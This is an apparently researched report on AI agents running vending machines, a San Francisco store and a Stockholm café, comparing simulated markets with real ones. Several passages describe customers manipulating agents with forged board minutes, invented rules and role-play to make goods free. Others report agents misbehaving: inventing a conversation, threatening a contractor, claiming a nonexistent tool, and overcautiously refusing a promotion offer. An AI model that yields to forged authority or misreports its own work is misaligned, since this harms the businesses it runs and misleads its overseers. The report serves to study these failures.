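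The loss is weak evidence about ordinary trade because the journalists were stress-testing the shop at Anthropic's request. It is more useful as a comparison with Anthropic's own shops. The newspaper tried the set-ups from both phases, so for part of the time its machine ran much the same software as Anthropic's shops, which by then rarely had a losing week. The most obvious difference was the people messaging the agent. The comparison isn't clean, since the reported loss covers both set-ups and Anthropic's employees had already had months to lose interest. But it suggests that a change of customers alone can bankrupt a shop that roughly breaks even.

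### Andon Market in San Francisco

Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026 on Union Street, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Unlike the office machines, it serves the general public. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 into an account and gave control of the store to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna found contractors, hired two assistants and chose the stock. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on a New York Times report, lists granola bars, honey, books about mushrooms, playing cards and many candles. A printed mug cost $28 and a bar of soap $10. The shelves had no price labels, so customers had to pick up a phone and ask Luna.

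The store lost money from the start. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article on bzh.life based on Bloomberg's reporting, put the early loss at about $13,000 and gave Luna's estimate that the store had to earn about $500 a day to break even. A month later, Observer reported Luna's figures as roughly $14,300 in monthly costs and $6,000 to $8,000 in monthly revenue. That revenue is $200 to $267 a day, about half of what Luna thought the store needed.

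Luna's estimate of the costs looks too low. Spider's Web reports that the assistants earn $22 to $24 an hour, and Observer describes both as full-time. At $22 an hour, two people working 40 hours a week would earn more than $7,600 a month. Rent brings the total to over $15,000, not counting the cost of goods. If the goods cost half their retail price, which is an assumption, the store would have to sell about $30,000 worth a month to cover its rent and wages.

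The lease contributed as much to the store's losses as the agent did. The rent is about $250 a day, compared with a daily fee of $2 in Vending-Bench, and in the spring it used up nearly all of the store's sales revenue. Luna could not avoid that cost, because Andon Labs had signed the lease. A capable human manager might have lost money there too, and there is no human-run store on the same terms for comparison. Luna added to the losses by making mistakes in the staff rota that closed the store for several days. Luna also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale in the store.

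In April, Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders thought that unlikely, and they were right. In August, The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* described both the store and the company's café in Stockholm as struggling to make a profit. In September, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026) that the businesses on Andon Labs' platform were still losing money. The platform also runs the company's vending machines and radio stations. The article treats all of these together, so it does not show whether the machines in Anthropic's offices, which Petersson had praised in June, were losing money.

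Andon Market is closer to ordinary trade than any of the vending machines, because it has a landlord, paid staff and passers-by for customers. But in one respect it is more sheltered than the simulation, where an agent that runs out of money soon goes bankrupt. By Luna's own figures, the store was losing $6,300 to $8,300 a month, so $100,000 would last 12 to 16 months even if fitting out the store had cost nothing. An ordinary owner would then have to close or find more money, but Backlund hopes to keep Luna running for all three years of the lease. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that the store's backers will cover rent and operations for the whole period, though it wrongly calls Andon Labs an arm of Anthropic. Andon Labs also formally employs the two assistants and guarantees their pay.

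The effect of publicity on sales is harder to measure. Some visitors come because of Luna, including one who jokingly told Axios that he had been trying to "gaslight" it. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the store had no clear purpose beyond marketing Andon Labs, and conceded that covering its first firing helped with that marketing. Few new gift shops get free coverage in the national press, so an unknown store with the same stock and prices would probably have sold less.

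### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café in Stockholm's Vasastan district on 18 April 2026, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026). The agent in charge, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini, had a budget of a little over $21,000 and hired two baristas. The café looks like any other from the street and serves avocado toast and cinnamon buns, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

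Early reports give different impressions of the café's finances because one headline relied on revenue, not profit. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* based its headline on the 44,000 kronor, about $4,659, that the café took in over two weeks. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported slightly higher sales, over $5,700, but added that less than $5,000 was left of the original budget. If the takings went into the same account as the budget, the café had spent more than $21,000 by then. Much of that went on one-time set-up costs, so spending should have slowed afterwards. Even so, a business that has used up three quarters of its capital within weeks of opening is not booming financially.

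The café's display may have added to the confusion. Business Today (2026) describes a screen on the wall with a live profit counter. If the counter leaves out fixed costs, as the café's published profit chart does, it could rise all day while the café lost money.

The sales were also less impressive than they looked in the headline, at about 3,100 kronor a day. Qahwa World estimates 50 to 80 customers a day, which works out to roughly 40 to 60 kronor each. The daily sales had to cover ingredients, two baristas and the premises.

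The timing of the sales suggests that publicity helped. Backlund told Observer that the café took 10,000 kronor in its first week, which leaves about 34,000 for the second. Sales more than tripled even though the café had so little signage that one visitor walked past the entrance twice. During that second week, an AFP photographer visited on 27 April and Business Today published an article two days later. No one has recorded why each customer came, but curiosity explains the sudden jump in sales better than an improvement in Mona's management does.

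Mona also made bad purchases. Before the opening, it ordered a lot of tomatoes two weeks too early, and they rotted. Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes Andon Labs' own account on his blog, mentions 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame". These orders got a lot of attention, but eggs and canned tomatoes are cheap, so they can account for only a small part of what the café spent.

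Like the store, the café has a lease and a budget from Andon Labs and is openly run by an AI. A greeting describes it as the first AI-run café, and anyone can call Mona from a phone on the wall. The reports of continuing losses in August and September include the café, so its limited early boom did not make it profitable.

### What changed along with the market

The real businesses did worse than the simulated ones, with the partial exception of Anthropic's later shops. The difference is hard to attribute to real-world conditions alone, because any two rows of the table differ in more than one way.

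| Business | Period | Model | Customers | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench (simulated) | published February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of nine | a demand formula | $500 grew to $2,218 on average |
| Anthropic shop, phase one | March–April 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic staff | a loss |
| Anthropic shops, phase two | up to December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Anthropic staff in three cities | few loss-making weeks |
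| Wall Street Journal machine | three weeks from November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 at first | almost 70 journalists | lost over $1,000 |
| Andon Market | from April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at opening | the public | still losing money in September 2026 |
| Stockholm café | from April 2026 | Gemini at opening | the public | still losing money in September 2026 |

The step from Vending-Bench to the first office shop changed the least. The code was almost the same, but the model was different and the agent could now talk to its customers. The change of model probably didn't cause the loss, because Sonnet 3.7 was the newer of the two and newer models have usually, though not always, done better in the simulation. The customers are therefore the most likely cause. But the harness is also part of the explanation, since customers could bargain with the agent only because its builders had connected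 it to Slack. If customers had been given only a touchscreen, the shop might have made a profit.

In the second phase, Anthropic introduced better models, tools that showed the agent its costs, mandatory research before each quote and two more agents, while customers grew bored. Any of these changes could have raised profits. The harness was also very different from the simple one Andon Labs uses in its simulations, so no benchmark had tested the agent that produced the improved results. Andon Labs was rewriting the simulation too, so a Vending-Bench 2 score and the office shop's loss in early 2025 come from different models, software and market rules.

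Human supervision also complicates the comparison. People checked the office agents' purchases and got them out of trouble, while the simulated agents never had such help. Without a real shop that ran unsupervised, or a simulation that included a supervisor, researchers can't separate the effect of supervision from the effect of a real market. Supervision probably improved the real results, which would make the true gap between simulated and real performance larger than the published losses suggest.

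Results also depend on when a trial is run, partly because the novelty of an AI shopkeeper affects trade. In Anthropic's office, novelty reduced profits because it led employees to test the agent, and profits improved as it wore off. At the café, novelty probably brought in customers, so sales could fall as it fades. The models change too. The founders told KTVU that they would replace Luna's model whenever a better one came out, so a full year's accounts for the store may cover several different agents. Luna also wrote in Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post about the store, that some of its tools were buggy and others lacked features. Fixing those problems would change the results again.

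Researchers cannot use the store and the café to compare models either. Petersson and Backlund acknowledged on Latent Space that two sites are too few to show which models make a profit in the real world. If the café broke even next year while the store kept losing money, nobody could tell whether the reason was Gemini, the coffee business or a cheaper lease.

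## How simulated customers differ from real ones

Petersson told PYMNTS in *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that the biggest reason the agent did worse in the first office shop was that customers could talk to it. Simulated customers can also buy more or less at a given price than real people would, which affects the agent's simulated income every day.

### Where Vending-Bench's sales come from

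In the first version of Vending-Bench, GPT-4o makes up each product's usual sales, reference price and elasticity, the three numbers in the demand formula. The program stores them and uses them to calculate each day's sales, following the steps Backlund and Petersson list.

Suppose GPT-4o sets the machine's normal cola sales at eight cans a day at $2.00, with an elasticity of 1.5. The agent charges $2.20, which is 10% more, so the program cuts sales by 15%, to 6.8 cans. It then multiplies by factors for the weekday, month and weather, which might raise the figure to 8.5 on a sunny Saturday in June. The program also adjusts for variety, rewarding a good range of products and cutting sales by up to half if the range is poor or too wide. Finally, it adds random noise, rounds the result and caps it at the number of cans in the machine.

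An agent can learn these patterns from its sales, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the weekend peak. But the responses to price that it learns come from GPT-4o's estimates of how cola drinkers behave. The agent may also start with an advantage it would not have in a real office. Language models learn from much the same text, so an agent's first estimate of a fair price for cola may be closer to GPT-4o's than to that of the people walking past a real machine. One could test this conjecture by having several different models supply the three numbers.

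The formula also treats each product almost separately. Apart from the variety adjustment, cutting the price of cola doesn't reduce sales of the lemonade next to it. The formula leaves out anything outside the machine, such as the free Coke Zero in the staff fridge at Anthropic's office.

A language model's guesses about demand have some value. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) had a model play a shopper choosing between brands of nappies, 1,000 times at each price. The share choosing Pampers mostly fell as the price rose, with odd upticks at prices of 35 and 40. That is roughly the shape an economist would expect, but the shape alone is not enough for a shop to decide how many packets to order.

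*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) shows how badly a model can misjudge the quantity customers will buy. It compared several models' forecasts with survey answers from 97 people, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. At a price of 300 yuan, a model with no special training predicted 1.197 purchases per person per month, while the people's answers implied 0.317. The model had picked the same price as the most profitable method in the study, but a shop that followed its forecast would have ordered almost four times as much stock as it could sell.

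The best evidence for simulated consumers comes from Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. They used 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. Their simulated consumers reached 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer the same survey twice. The result is impressive, but it covers only what people say they would buy when they don't have to spend any money. It also depended on the method. Models gave unrealistic ratings when asked directly for a number, so the researchers derived ratings from the meaning of written answers instead. Vending-Bench prompts GPT-4o for numbers directly.

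Results are weaker across a wider range of human behaviour. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the spread of answers that groups of people gave in 20 datasets, on matters from moral dilemmas to economic choices. On its scale, 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular, and 100 is a perfect match. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models did better, so current ones would probably score higher. But training models to follow instructions made them worse at predicting answers to questions on which people disagree. This matters for simulated customers because real ones disagree about most products, and a shop's sales of each product come from the minority who want it.

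### AutoVend's customers

*AutoVend* replaces many of these guesses with data. A company that operates smart vending machines supplied six months of order records from 99 real machines, covering 220,128 units sold. In the simulation, the agent starts with 40,000 yuan and runs 20 machines for 180 simulated days in factories, universities, housing blocks, offices and commercial sites such as hotels.

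The simulator gives every product on a machine an attraction score each day:

attraction = base attraction × √(share of the machine that is full) × (units on display ÷ 5, at most 1) × (price ÷ reference price)^(−ε) × weather and holidays

Here ε is the price elasticity. If ε is 3, a price 10% above the reference cuts the product's attraction by about a quarter. A half-empty machine makes everything in it less attractive, and so does showing only one or two units of a product.

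The program then adds up the attraction of all the products to get W and compares it with U, a fixed weight for the option of buying nothing:

expected purchases = U × W ÷ (U + W)

Better stock or lower prices raise sales almost in proportion when W is small, but sales level off near U when W is large, because nearly everyone who might buy something already does. A random factor makes some days busier than others, and a busy day makes the next one more likely to be busy. Each customer picks a product with a probability equal to its share of W, so lowering the price of cola takes sales from lemonade. If the chosen product has run out, the sale is lost.

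The sales records determine how popular each product is, how tastes differ between sites and how much each machine sells on a normal day. The designers chose the elasticities themselves, setting them between 2.4 and 3.5 depending on the type of site, along with the profit margins, the effects of weather and the operating costs.

To test the demand model, the designers re-estimated its data-based numbers using only records from before a certain date. They then simulated the following eight weeks on 67 machines, using the products each machine actually stocked. Total simulated sales came within 0.7% of the real total. Forecasts for single machines were much less accurate, because over- and underestimates cancel out only in the total. The weekly errors for single machines added up to 47.3% of sales, compared with 56.1% when assuming that each machine would repeat its average from the previous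 four weeks, and 60.6% under a cruder rule. Within a machine, the median correlation between the simulated and real rankings of products was 0.577, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

This check is much better than none, and the simulator did beat the simple rules. It is accurate enough to predict that a vending machine in a factory will sell more of one kind of drink than another, but too rough to predict a particular machine's sales next week.

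Five models each ran the business three times. As a baseline, the designers wrote a fixed program that orders stock based on the past 30 days of sales, restocks each site weekly and tries small price changes to see whether gross profit rises. The pricing shortfall in the table is the gross profit a machine loses each day because its prices differ from the best prices a search could find for the same stock.

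| Operator | Final net assets (yuan) | Shelf space filled | Pricing shortfall per machine per day (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 89% | 30.18 |
| Rule-based program | 210,970 | 65% | 4.32 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 61% | 2.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 82% | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 32% | 1.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 42% | 3.29 |

All 15 runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the fixed program, which it did in all of its runs. Some of the other models' weaknesses seem likely to carry over to real machines. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left machines completely empty on a quarter of all site-days, which would lose sales in a real market too.

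The pricing results are harder to interpret. GPT-6.1 Sol earned the most but also had by far the largest pricing shortfall. At 30.18 yuan per machine per day, the shortfall comes to about 109,000 yuan over 20 machines and 180 days, more than a third of what it finished with. The demand formula may explain why. With the published settings, doubling every price on a typical real shelf would cut unit sales by 58% to 77%. On a machine filled with the most popular products, it would cut them by only 11% to 23%, because W is so far above U that most customers would still buy something. Agents may charge up to twice the reference price, so an agent that stocks its machines well could make a lot of money in AutoVend by charging close to that limit.

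Real customers might put up with that in a factory with no other shop nearby, or they might start bringing drinks from home. Neither the sales records nor the test on later sales shows which they would do.

### Why matching past sales does not validate a price response

AutoVend states that its responses to price and weather remain unvalidated. The test could not check the price response because it was run at reference prices, so price ÷ reference price in the formula was always 1. Since 1 raised to any power is 1, an elasticity of 1.5 or 10 would have produced the same result.

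Using the prices customers really paid would not fully solve the problem. An operator may charge more in hotels than in factories because hotel guests are willing to pay more. Hotel machines could then sell as much as factory machines despite the higher price, even if each guest were quite sensitive to price. Measuring how customers respond to a price requires changing it while keeping other conditions as similar as possible, for instance by switching one machine between two prices in alternate weeks.

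A simple example shows how much a wrong elasticity can cost. Suppose a product costs the shop 1 to buy, and customers buy A × p^(−e) units at price p, where e is the elasticity and A is the number they would buy at a price of 1. Profit is then:

profit = (p − 1) × A × p^(−e)

A slightly higher price earns more on each unit but sells fewer units. The two effects balance when p = e × (p − 1), so for any elasticity above 1 the best price is:

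p = e ÷ (e − 1)

An agent that learned an elasticity of 3.5 in a simulation will charge 3.5 ÷ 2.5 = 1.40. If real customers have an elasticity of 1.5, the best price is 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3.00. With A = 1,000, the profits are as follows.

| Price charged | Profit if e = 3.5 | Profit if e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 123 | 241 |
| 3.00 | 43 | 385 |

The agent that charges 1.40 in the real shop earns 241, about 37% less than the 385 it could have earned. The opposite mistake is worse. An agent that learned an elasticity of 1.5 in simulation and meets real customers with an elasticity of 3.5 charges 3.00 and loses about 65% of the profit it could have made.

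With the same figures, the ranking of two agents can reverse. Suppose one agent always charges 1.40 and the other always charges 3.00. In a simulation with an elasticity of 3.5, the low-price agent earns nearly three times as much as the high-price one. In a market with an elasticity of 1.5, the high-price agent earns 59% more. The agents price the same way in both cases, so the simulation's designers determined which one would win when they chose the elasticity.

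An agent can escape this trap by experimenting with prices and learning how its real customers respond. AutoVend's fixed program already does this in a simple way. But the agent in Anthropic's first shop raised a price because of high demand only once in a month, so agents may not experiment unless instructed to.

The agent at the Stockholm café made a similar mistake about opening hours rather than price. By then Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, and its staff asked the agent to justify the hours. According to Petersson, the agent analysed its sales and concluded that the current hours were the best ones because it had no sales outside them. The café had never been open at other times, so its records could show how trade varied during the day but not how many people would have bought coffee an hour before it opened. To find out, the café would have had to open earlier for a while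 and pay extra wages.

Vending-Bench cannot expose this error because its formula produces sales for whole days and the machine never closes. AutoVend comes closer to exposing it because it hides the sales an agent loses when a product runs out. An agent that reads low sales as low demand may then stop stocking something customers wanted.

Researchers are trying to make simulated customers respond to price more realistically. In *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, Huang and Wang (2026) have a language model estimate how likely each of many invented people is to buy a product at a given price, then weight those people to fit real data. The method predicts a range of possible sales, which shows a manager how uncertain the forecast is, and it predicted demand better overall than the other models they tried. *MALLES* (2026) trains the language model itself on real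 transactions. It reports that this training taught the model more about price sensitivity, based on a test on 1,000 cases from industrial sales data.

Either approach should beat asking GPT-4o for an elasticity. Past transactions still have the weakness described above, because they record only the prices sellers chose to charge. A simulator trained on them can be trusted at a new price once someone has charged that price and compared the results with the simulator's prediction.

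### Customers who talk

In a simulated business, a second language model could play the customers and write to the agent. Researchers already do this in tests of customer service, where such a model is called a user simulator. A widely used test, τ-bench, gives the simulator a goal, such as returning part of an order. The agent has to follow the company's rules and make the right changes in a database. People can take the simulator's place while everything else stays the same, so researchers can use the test to compare the simulator directly with people.

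In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on all 165 tasks in the retail and airline parts of the test. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, and 77.8% with the most favourable one.

The conversations suggest why. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once, such as a full name, email address and order number, while a person might say only that they needed help with a return. When something went wrong, people complained, but simulators often calmly suggested another approach. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent.

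They also combined six measures of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Better models were not reliably better at playing customers, which is less hopeful than Hu and colleagues' result with survey questions. Predicting how a group will answer a question may be a different skill from behaving like an impatient customer for ten minutes.

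Telling a simulator how people behave did not fix the problem. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Tests with simulated customers can underestimate an agent's success with real ones as well as overestimate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of the retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. This is the four-country comparison that *Measurement Without Validity* summarises. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0% of American participants.

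Part of that pattern may come from how the tasks were chosen. A task counted as hardest if the agent had failed all five attempts with a simulator. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so a sixth attempt with the same simulator might also have gone better. The overall difference is also smaller than the differences at single levels. The selection set the agent's average success rate with simulated customers at exactly 50%, and its average with American participants was 45.2%.

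The choice of simulator mattered about as much. On the full set of retail tasks, changing the model that played the customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

An average can also hide large differences between customers. The agent succeeded at 50.6% of tasks when participants spoke Standard American English and 39.4% when they spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in that age group spoke AAVE. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A shop whose customers resemble the older AAVE speakers could do noticeably worse than its simulated results suggest, even if the simulation is right on average.

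Both studies probably understate the gap between simulated and real customers. Their participants were paid to play customers with goals somebody else had written. They had not spent their own money and could not keep the goods, so they had no reason to press for a discount or invent a story to get one. The studies measure how people talk while pursuing a fixed goal, so they miss how real customers decide what they want while shopping.

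### What real customers asked for

An employee jokingly asked the AI agent running Anthropic's office shop for a tungsten cube. Others joined in, and the agent began to offer what it called specialty metal items. Customers also got it to lower prices it had already quoted, and it gave away some goods, including a tungsten cube. Anthropic recounts that an employee questioned why the shop offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

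The same agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, which its training had prepared it for. That training had not prepared it for requests that were merely cheeky. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the agent too willing to agree to customers' requests. Anthropic later added the chief executive agent partly to stop the indiscriminate discounts and free items. The Decoder reports that giveaways then fell by half, though there were still quite a few.

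Other customers asked for much more. At one of the machines in Andon Labs' safety report, an agent offered $50 of store credit for $1 during a "happy hour". A customer asked for a thousand of these offers, and the agent agreed to provide $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay with the new credit. Another customer ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent later cancelled the orders from this promotion.

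Journalists at The Wall Street Journal used persistence and forged documents to get free goods from the agent. According to the reporter's account in To Vima, one colleague sent more than 140 messages and convinced the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. The agent announced a free-for-all meant to last one day. Another journalist then cited an invented company rule, and the agent set every price to zero. Anthropic brought in a newer model and the chief executive agent, which resisted for a while. The first journalist came back with fake minutes of a board meeting that suspended the chief executive's authority. Both agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

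Customers simulated by a formula can't try to deceive an agent, for example by forging board minutes. Adding one of the simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested to Vending-Bench would give the agent customers to talk to, but those simulators are polite and cooperative, so they probably wouldn't try this kind of deception either.

Agents can also be too suspicious. At the café, Gemini agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount, which Petersson cited as one reason for replacing it. Its successor, GPT-5.5, was much harder to manipulate, but it also refused when an influencer offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free. Petersson thought the offer was probably worth taking, though nobody knows how many of the followers would have come. A shopkeeper has to tell these two requests apart, but a simulation full of cheats would reward refusing the influencer,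 and one without any cheats wouldn't penalize a willingness to grant the discount.

### Are staff and journalists any more realistic?

These customers were arguably as artificial as the simulated ones. Willison wondered whether Anthropic's staff could be trusted not to trick the machine. AdExchanger's *Anthropic’s Vending Machine Goes Rogue; OpenAI Won’t Take Its Medicine* (2025) asked why anyone would test it with journalists. Anthropic described its employees as "not entirely typical customers".

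The objection is right that few people try to cheat. Most shoppers don't send 140 messages arguing with a vending machine. Business Today reports that most visitors to the Stockholm café order their coffee, sit down and leave without knowing that an AI runs it. A visitor who never picks up the phone on the wall behaves much like a customer in Vending-Bench. To simulate an ordinary day at a café like that, realistic price sensitivity probably matters more than realistic conversation.

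But the objection doesn't make the simulation right, because customers who cannot talk never cheat, and even a little cheating can be expensive. Suppose a shop makes $100 a day by selling 100 customers one item each, for $5, that cost the shop $4. If one customer a day talks the agent into a free item, the shop loses the $4 cost and the $1 of profit, or 5% of its earnings. The shop could bear that, but the $50,000 of credit is a much larger loss. If customers had spent all of it on goods with the same margin, the shop would have needed the profit from 40,000 ordinary sales to pay for the stock.

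The losses also extend beyond sales to the customer who persuades the agent. In Anthropic's shop, many people used the discounts the agent had given out. At the newspaper, two or three determined journalists brought prices down to zero for everybody. Even customers who would never forge a document will take a free drink. The share of customers who try to cheat is therefore a poor guide to the losses when one success can change the price for everyone.

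Much of this risk depends on the harness. If the checkout software refused any price below cost and limited credit to what a customer had paid, persuasive customers could still reduce the shop's profit but could not bankrupt it through discounts. Typical customers would then matter more than the most hostile ones, and a good demand model would predict earnings better. Without such limits, a shop open to the public has to expect at least a few customers like the journalists.

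Petersson describes a single 99% discount at the café in a talk but doesn't say how many visitors asked for one or got one, so we don't know how common such requests are. The café's agent handles them in writing or by phone, so Andon Labs could count them. Designers of a simulation could use the count to decide how many of its customers should ask for a discount like this.

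## How simulated suppliers and competitors differ from real ones

A shop's profit also depends on what it pays for stock, whether the goods arrive and what other sellers charge. Designers of simulated firms have modelled suppliers in several ways, each of which makes buying easier or harder than in a real market.

### Suppliers played by a language model

Backlund and Petersson write that an agent in the first Vending-Bench gets a reply only if it emails a wholesaler's real address. GPT-4o writes the reply using facts about the company, so the product list may be accurate, but it makes up the prices, and the goods don't have to be in stock anywhere.

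Fan and colleagues object to using a language model to play suppliers because its replies vary from run to run, which gives some agents cheaper stock by luck, and because it can be persuaded. GPT-4o has no costs to cover, so an eloquent agent may talk it into a loss-making price that no real wholesaler could accept. The researchers warn that this can turn a business test into "a jailbreaking contest", won by the agent best at getting another model to break its own rules.

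Suppliers' openness to persuasion matters most in Vending-Bench 2, where the best agents owe much of their profit to low buying prices. Its dishonest suppliers make bargaining harder, but a language model still plays them. When an agent invents a cheaper quote from another supplier, the simulated wholesaler can't phone that supplier to check. A high score may partly reflect skill at persuading a language model, which would help less with a salesperson who has to keep to a price list.

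### Suppliers that follow fixed rules

In E-Commerce Bench, where a program makes the suppliers' decisions, every supplier has a hidden floor for each product, the lowest price at which it will sell. One supplier, Ridge Express, opens at ¥149.81 for an item with a market reference price of ¥199.75 and a floor of ¥101.27. The test measures how much of the range between the reference price and the floor the agent secures:

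share secured = (reference price − price paid) ÷ (reference price − floor)

An agent that accepts the opening quote secures 49.94 ÷ 98.48, or 51%. One that bargains the price down to ¥110 secures 91%.

The program lowers its counter-offers less when the agent raises its own offers quickly. Research has found that conceding quickly is also a disadvantage in human bargaining. The language model that writes the supplier's messages can't change the outcome, because the program blocks any agreement at a price other than its current quote.

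Eloquence therefore doesn't help the agent, which is probably closer to real wholesaling than a supplier with no costs would be. But some real salespeople give a better price to a customer they want to keep, while the floor in E-Commerce Bench never drops for a loyal buyer. The floor never rises either, so a price the agent has won once stays above it all year. This makes a record of past deals more useful than it would be with a real supplier whose costs change.

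Some of the fraudulent suppliers set their minimum price at up to about one and a half times the honest supplier's minimum. For the Ridge Express item, that could be as high as about ¥152, which is more than the honest supplier's opening quote. These suppliers may also charge membership fees or promise discounts that never arrive. Others agree to a fair price and then deliver only 60% to 70% of the goods, or send defective ones that customers return at least 40% of the time.

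Fraudulent suppliers lower their prices more slowly during bargaining than even the toughest honest ones, which gives an agent a clue that it can't get from the opening quote. This clue is more useful where fraud is common. If only one supplier in a hundred cheats, an agent that bargains at length with everyone to detect fraud would waste much of its working day.

### Prices from real listings

The Alibaba.com listings behind Business Arena include minimum orders, which make the task more realistic because they can stop a small shop from testing a product with a few units. The agent can filter and rank suppliers by price, quality, minimum order and delivery time. GPT-5.6 Sol used these filters and rankings to write its own buying rules, under which it rejected risky products and spread its money over nine items in three categories.

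A listing shows what a seller advertises, which can differ from what a buyer pays or receives. It can't show whether a supplier will deliver late or send the wrong goods. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents buy through structured tools. The arena therefore doesn't test whether an agent can submit an offer on somebody else's website or manage a real inbox, as a real shop must.

### The stand-in wholesaler

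The first phase of Project Vend did little to test whether these simulated suppliers resemble real ones. The agent found real suppliers on the web, but Andon Labs stood in for them, and Anthropic writes that the set-up did not make this clear to the agent.

Andon Labs was probably a more forgiving supplier than most. It wanted the experiment to continue, so it had no reason to cheat the agent or drop a small and difficult customer. At one point the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent replied irritably and threatened to find another restocking service, and an ordinary contractor might have let it leave.

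The shop sold to real customers, but a stand-in partly simulated its supply side, so tough or unreliable wholesalers cannot explain why the agent lost money. That strengthens the case that the customers and the agent's own pricing caused the loss. But it also means that the shop closest in design to Vending-Bench provides almost no evidence about the supplier half of the simulation.

### Dealing with real suppliers

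In the second phase, the agent quoted higher prices and longer waits because it checked suppliers' websites. This suggests that the first agent had been guessing at supply conditions and that its guesses were too optimistic.

Humans still mediated between the agents and many of the companies they wanted to deal with. Andon Labs describes a customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million and asked an agent for new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, but a human reviewer blocked it. In Vending-Bench, a strange email like this has little consequence for the agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's complaints to the FBI went unanswered because, as Petersson told Latent Space, nobody had programmed a reply. A real institution might answer, complain or stop taking the agent's messages seriously. Human review prevented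 such damage, but also kept anyone from seeing how real organisations would have reacted.

Buying from a real website also takes more work than placing an order in a simulation. At one office machine, an agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a script that logged in to Amazon and filled a basket for a person to approve. It named the script and listed its inputs, but Andon Labs says the tool did not exist. At least some large websites do not keep agents out, however. Later agents bought from Amazon by operating a computer, and another Andon Labs agent, Bengt, signed up on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, as both a worker and a customer, looking for jobs it could resell at a profit.

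Bargaining skill is of little use to an agent that buys from a shop with fixed prices. Neither of Anthropic's reports on its office shops describes the agent haggling with a supplier. A wholesaler also has little reason to offer a discount to a machine that sells about $2,000 worth of goods, the average for Andon Labs' first seven machines. Persistent negotiation earns agents a lot in Vending-Bench 2, but it may be worth much less to a real business of the same size.

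The Stockholm café gives the clearest evidence of an agent dealing with ordinary suppliers. According to Daily Sabah, the café's AI manager, Mona, arranged contracts for electricity and internet and opened accounts with wholesalers for daily deliveries of bread and pastries. Real companies were therefore willing to supply an AI-managed business. They might have been less willing if no established company had been behind it, since a new business has no record of paying its bills.

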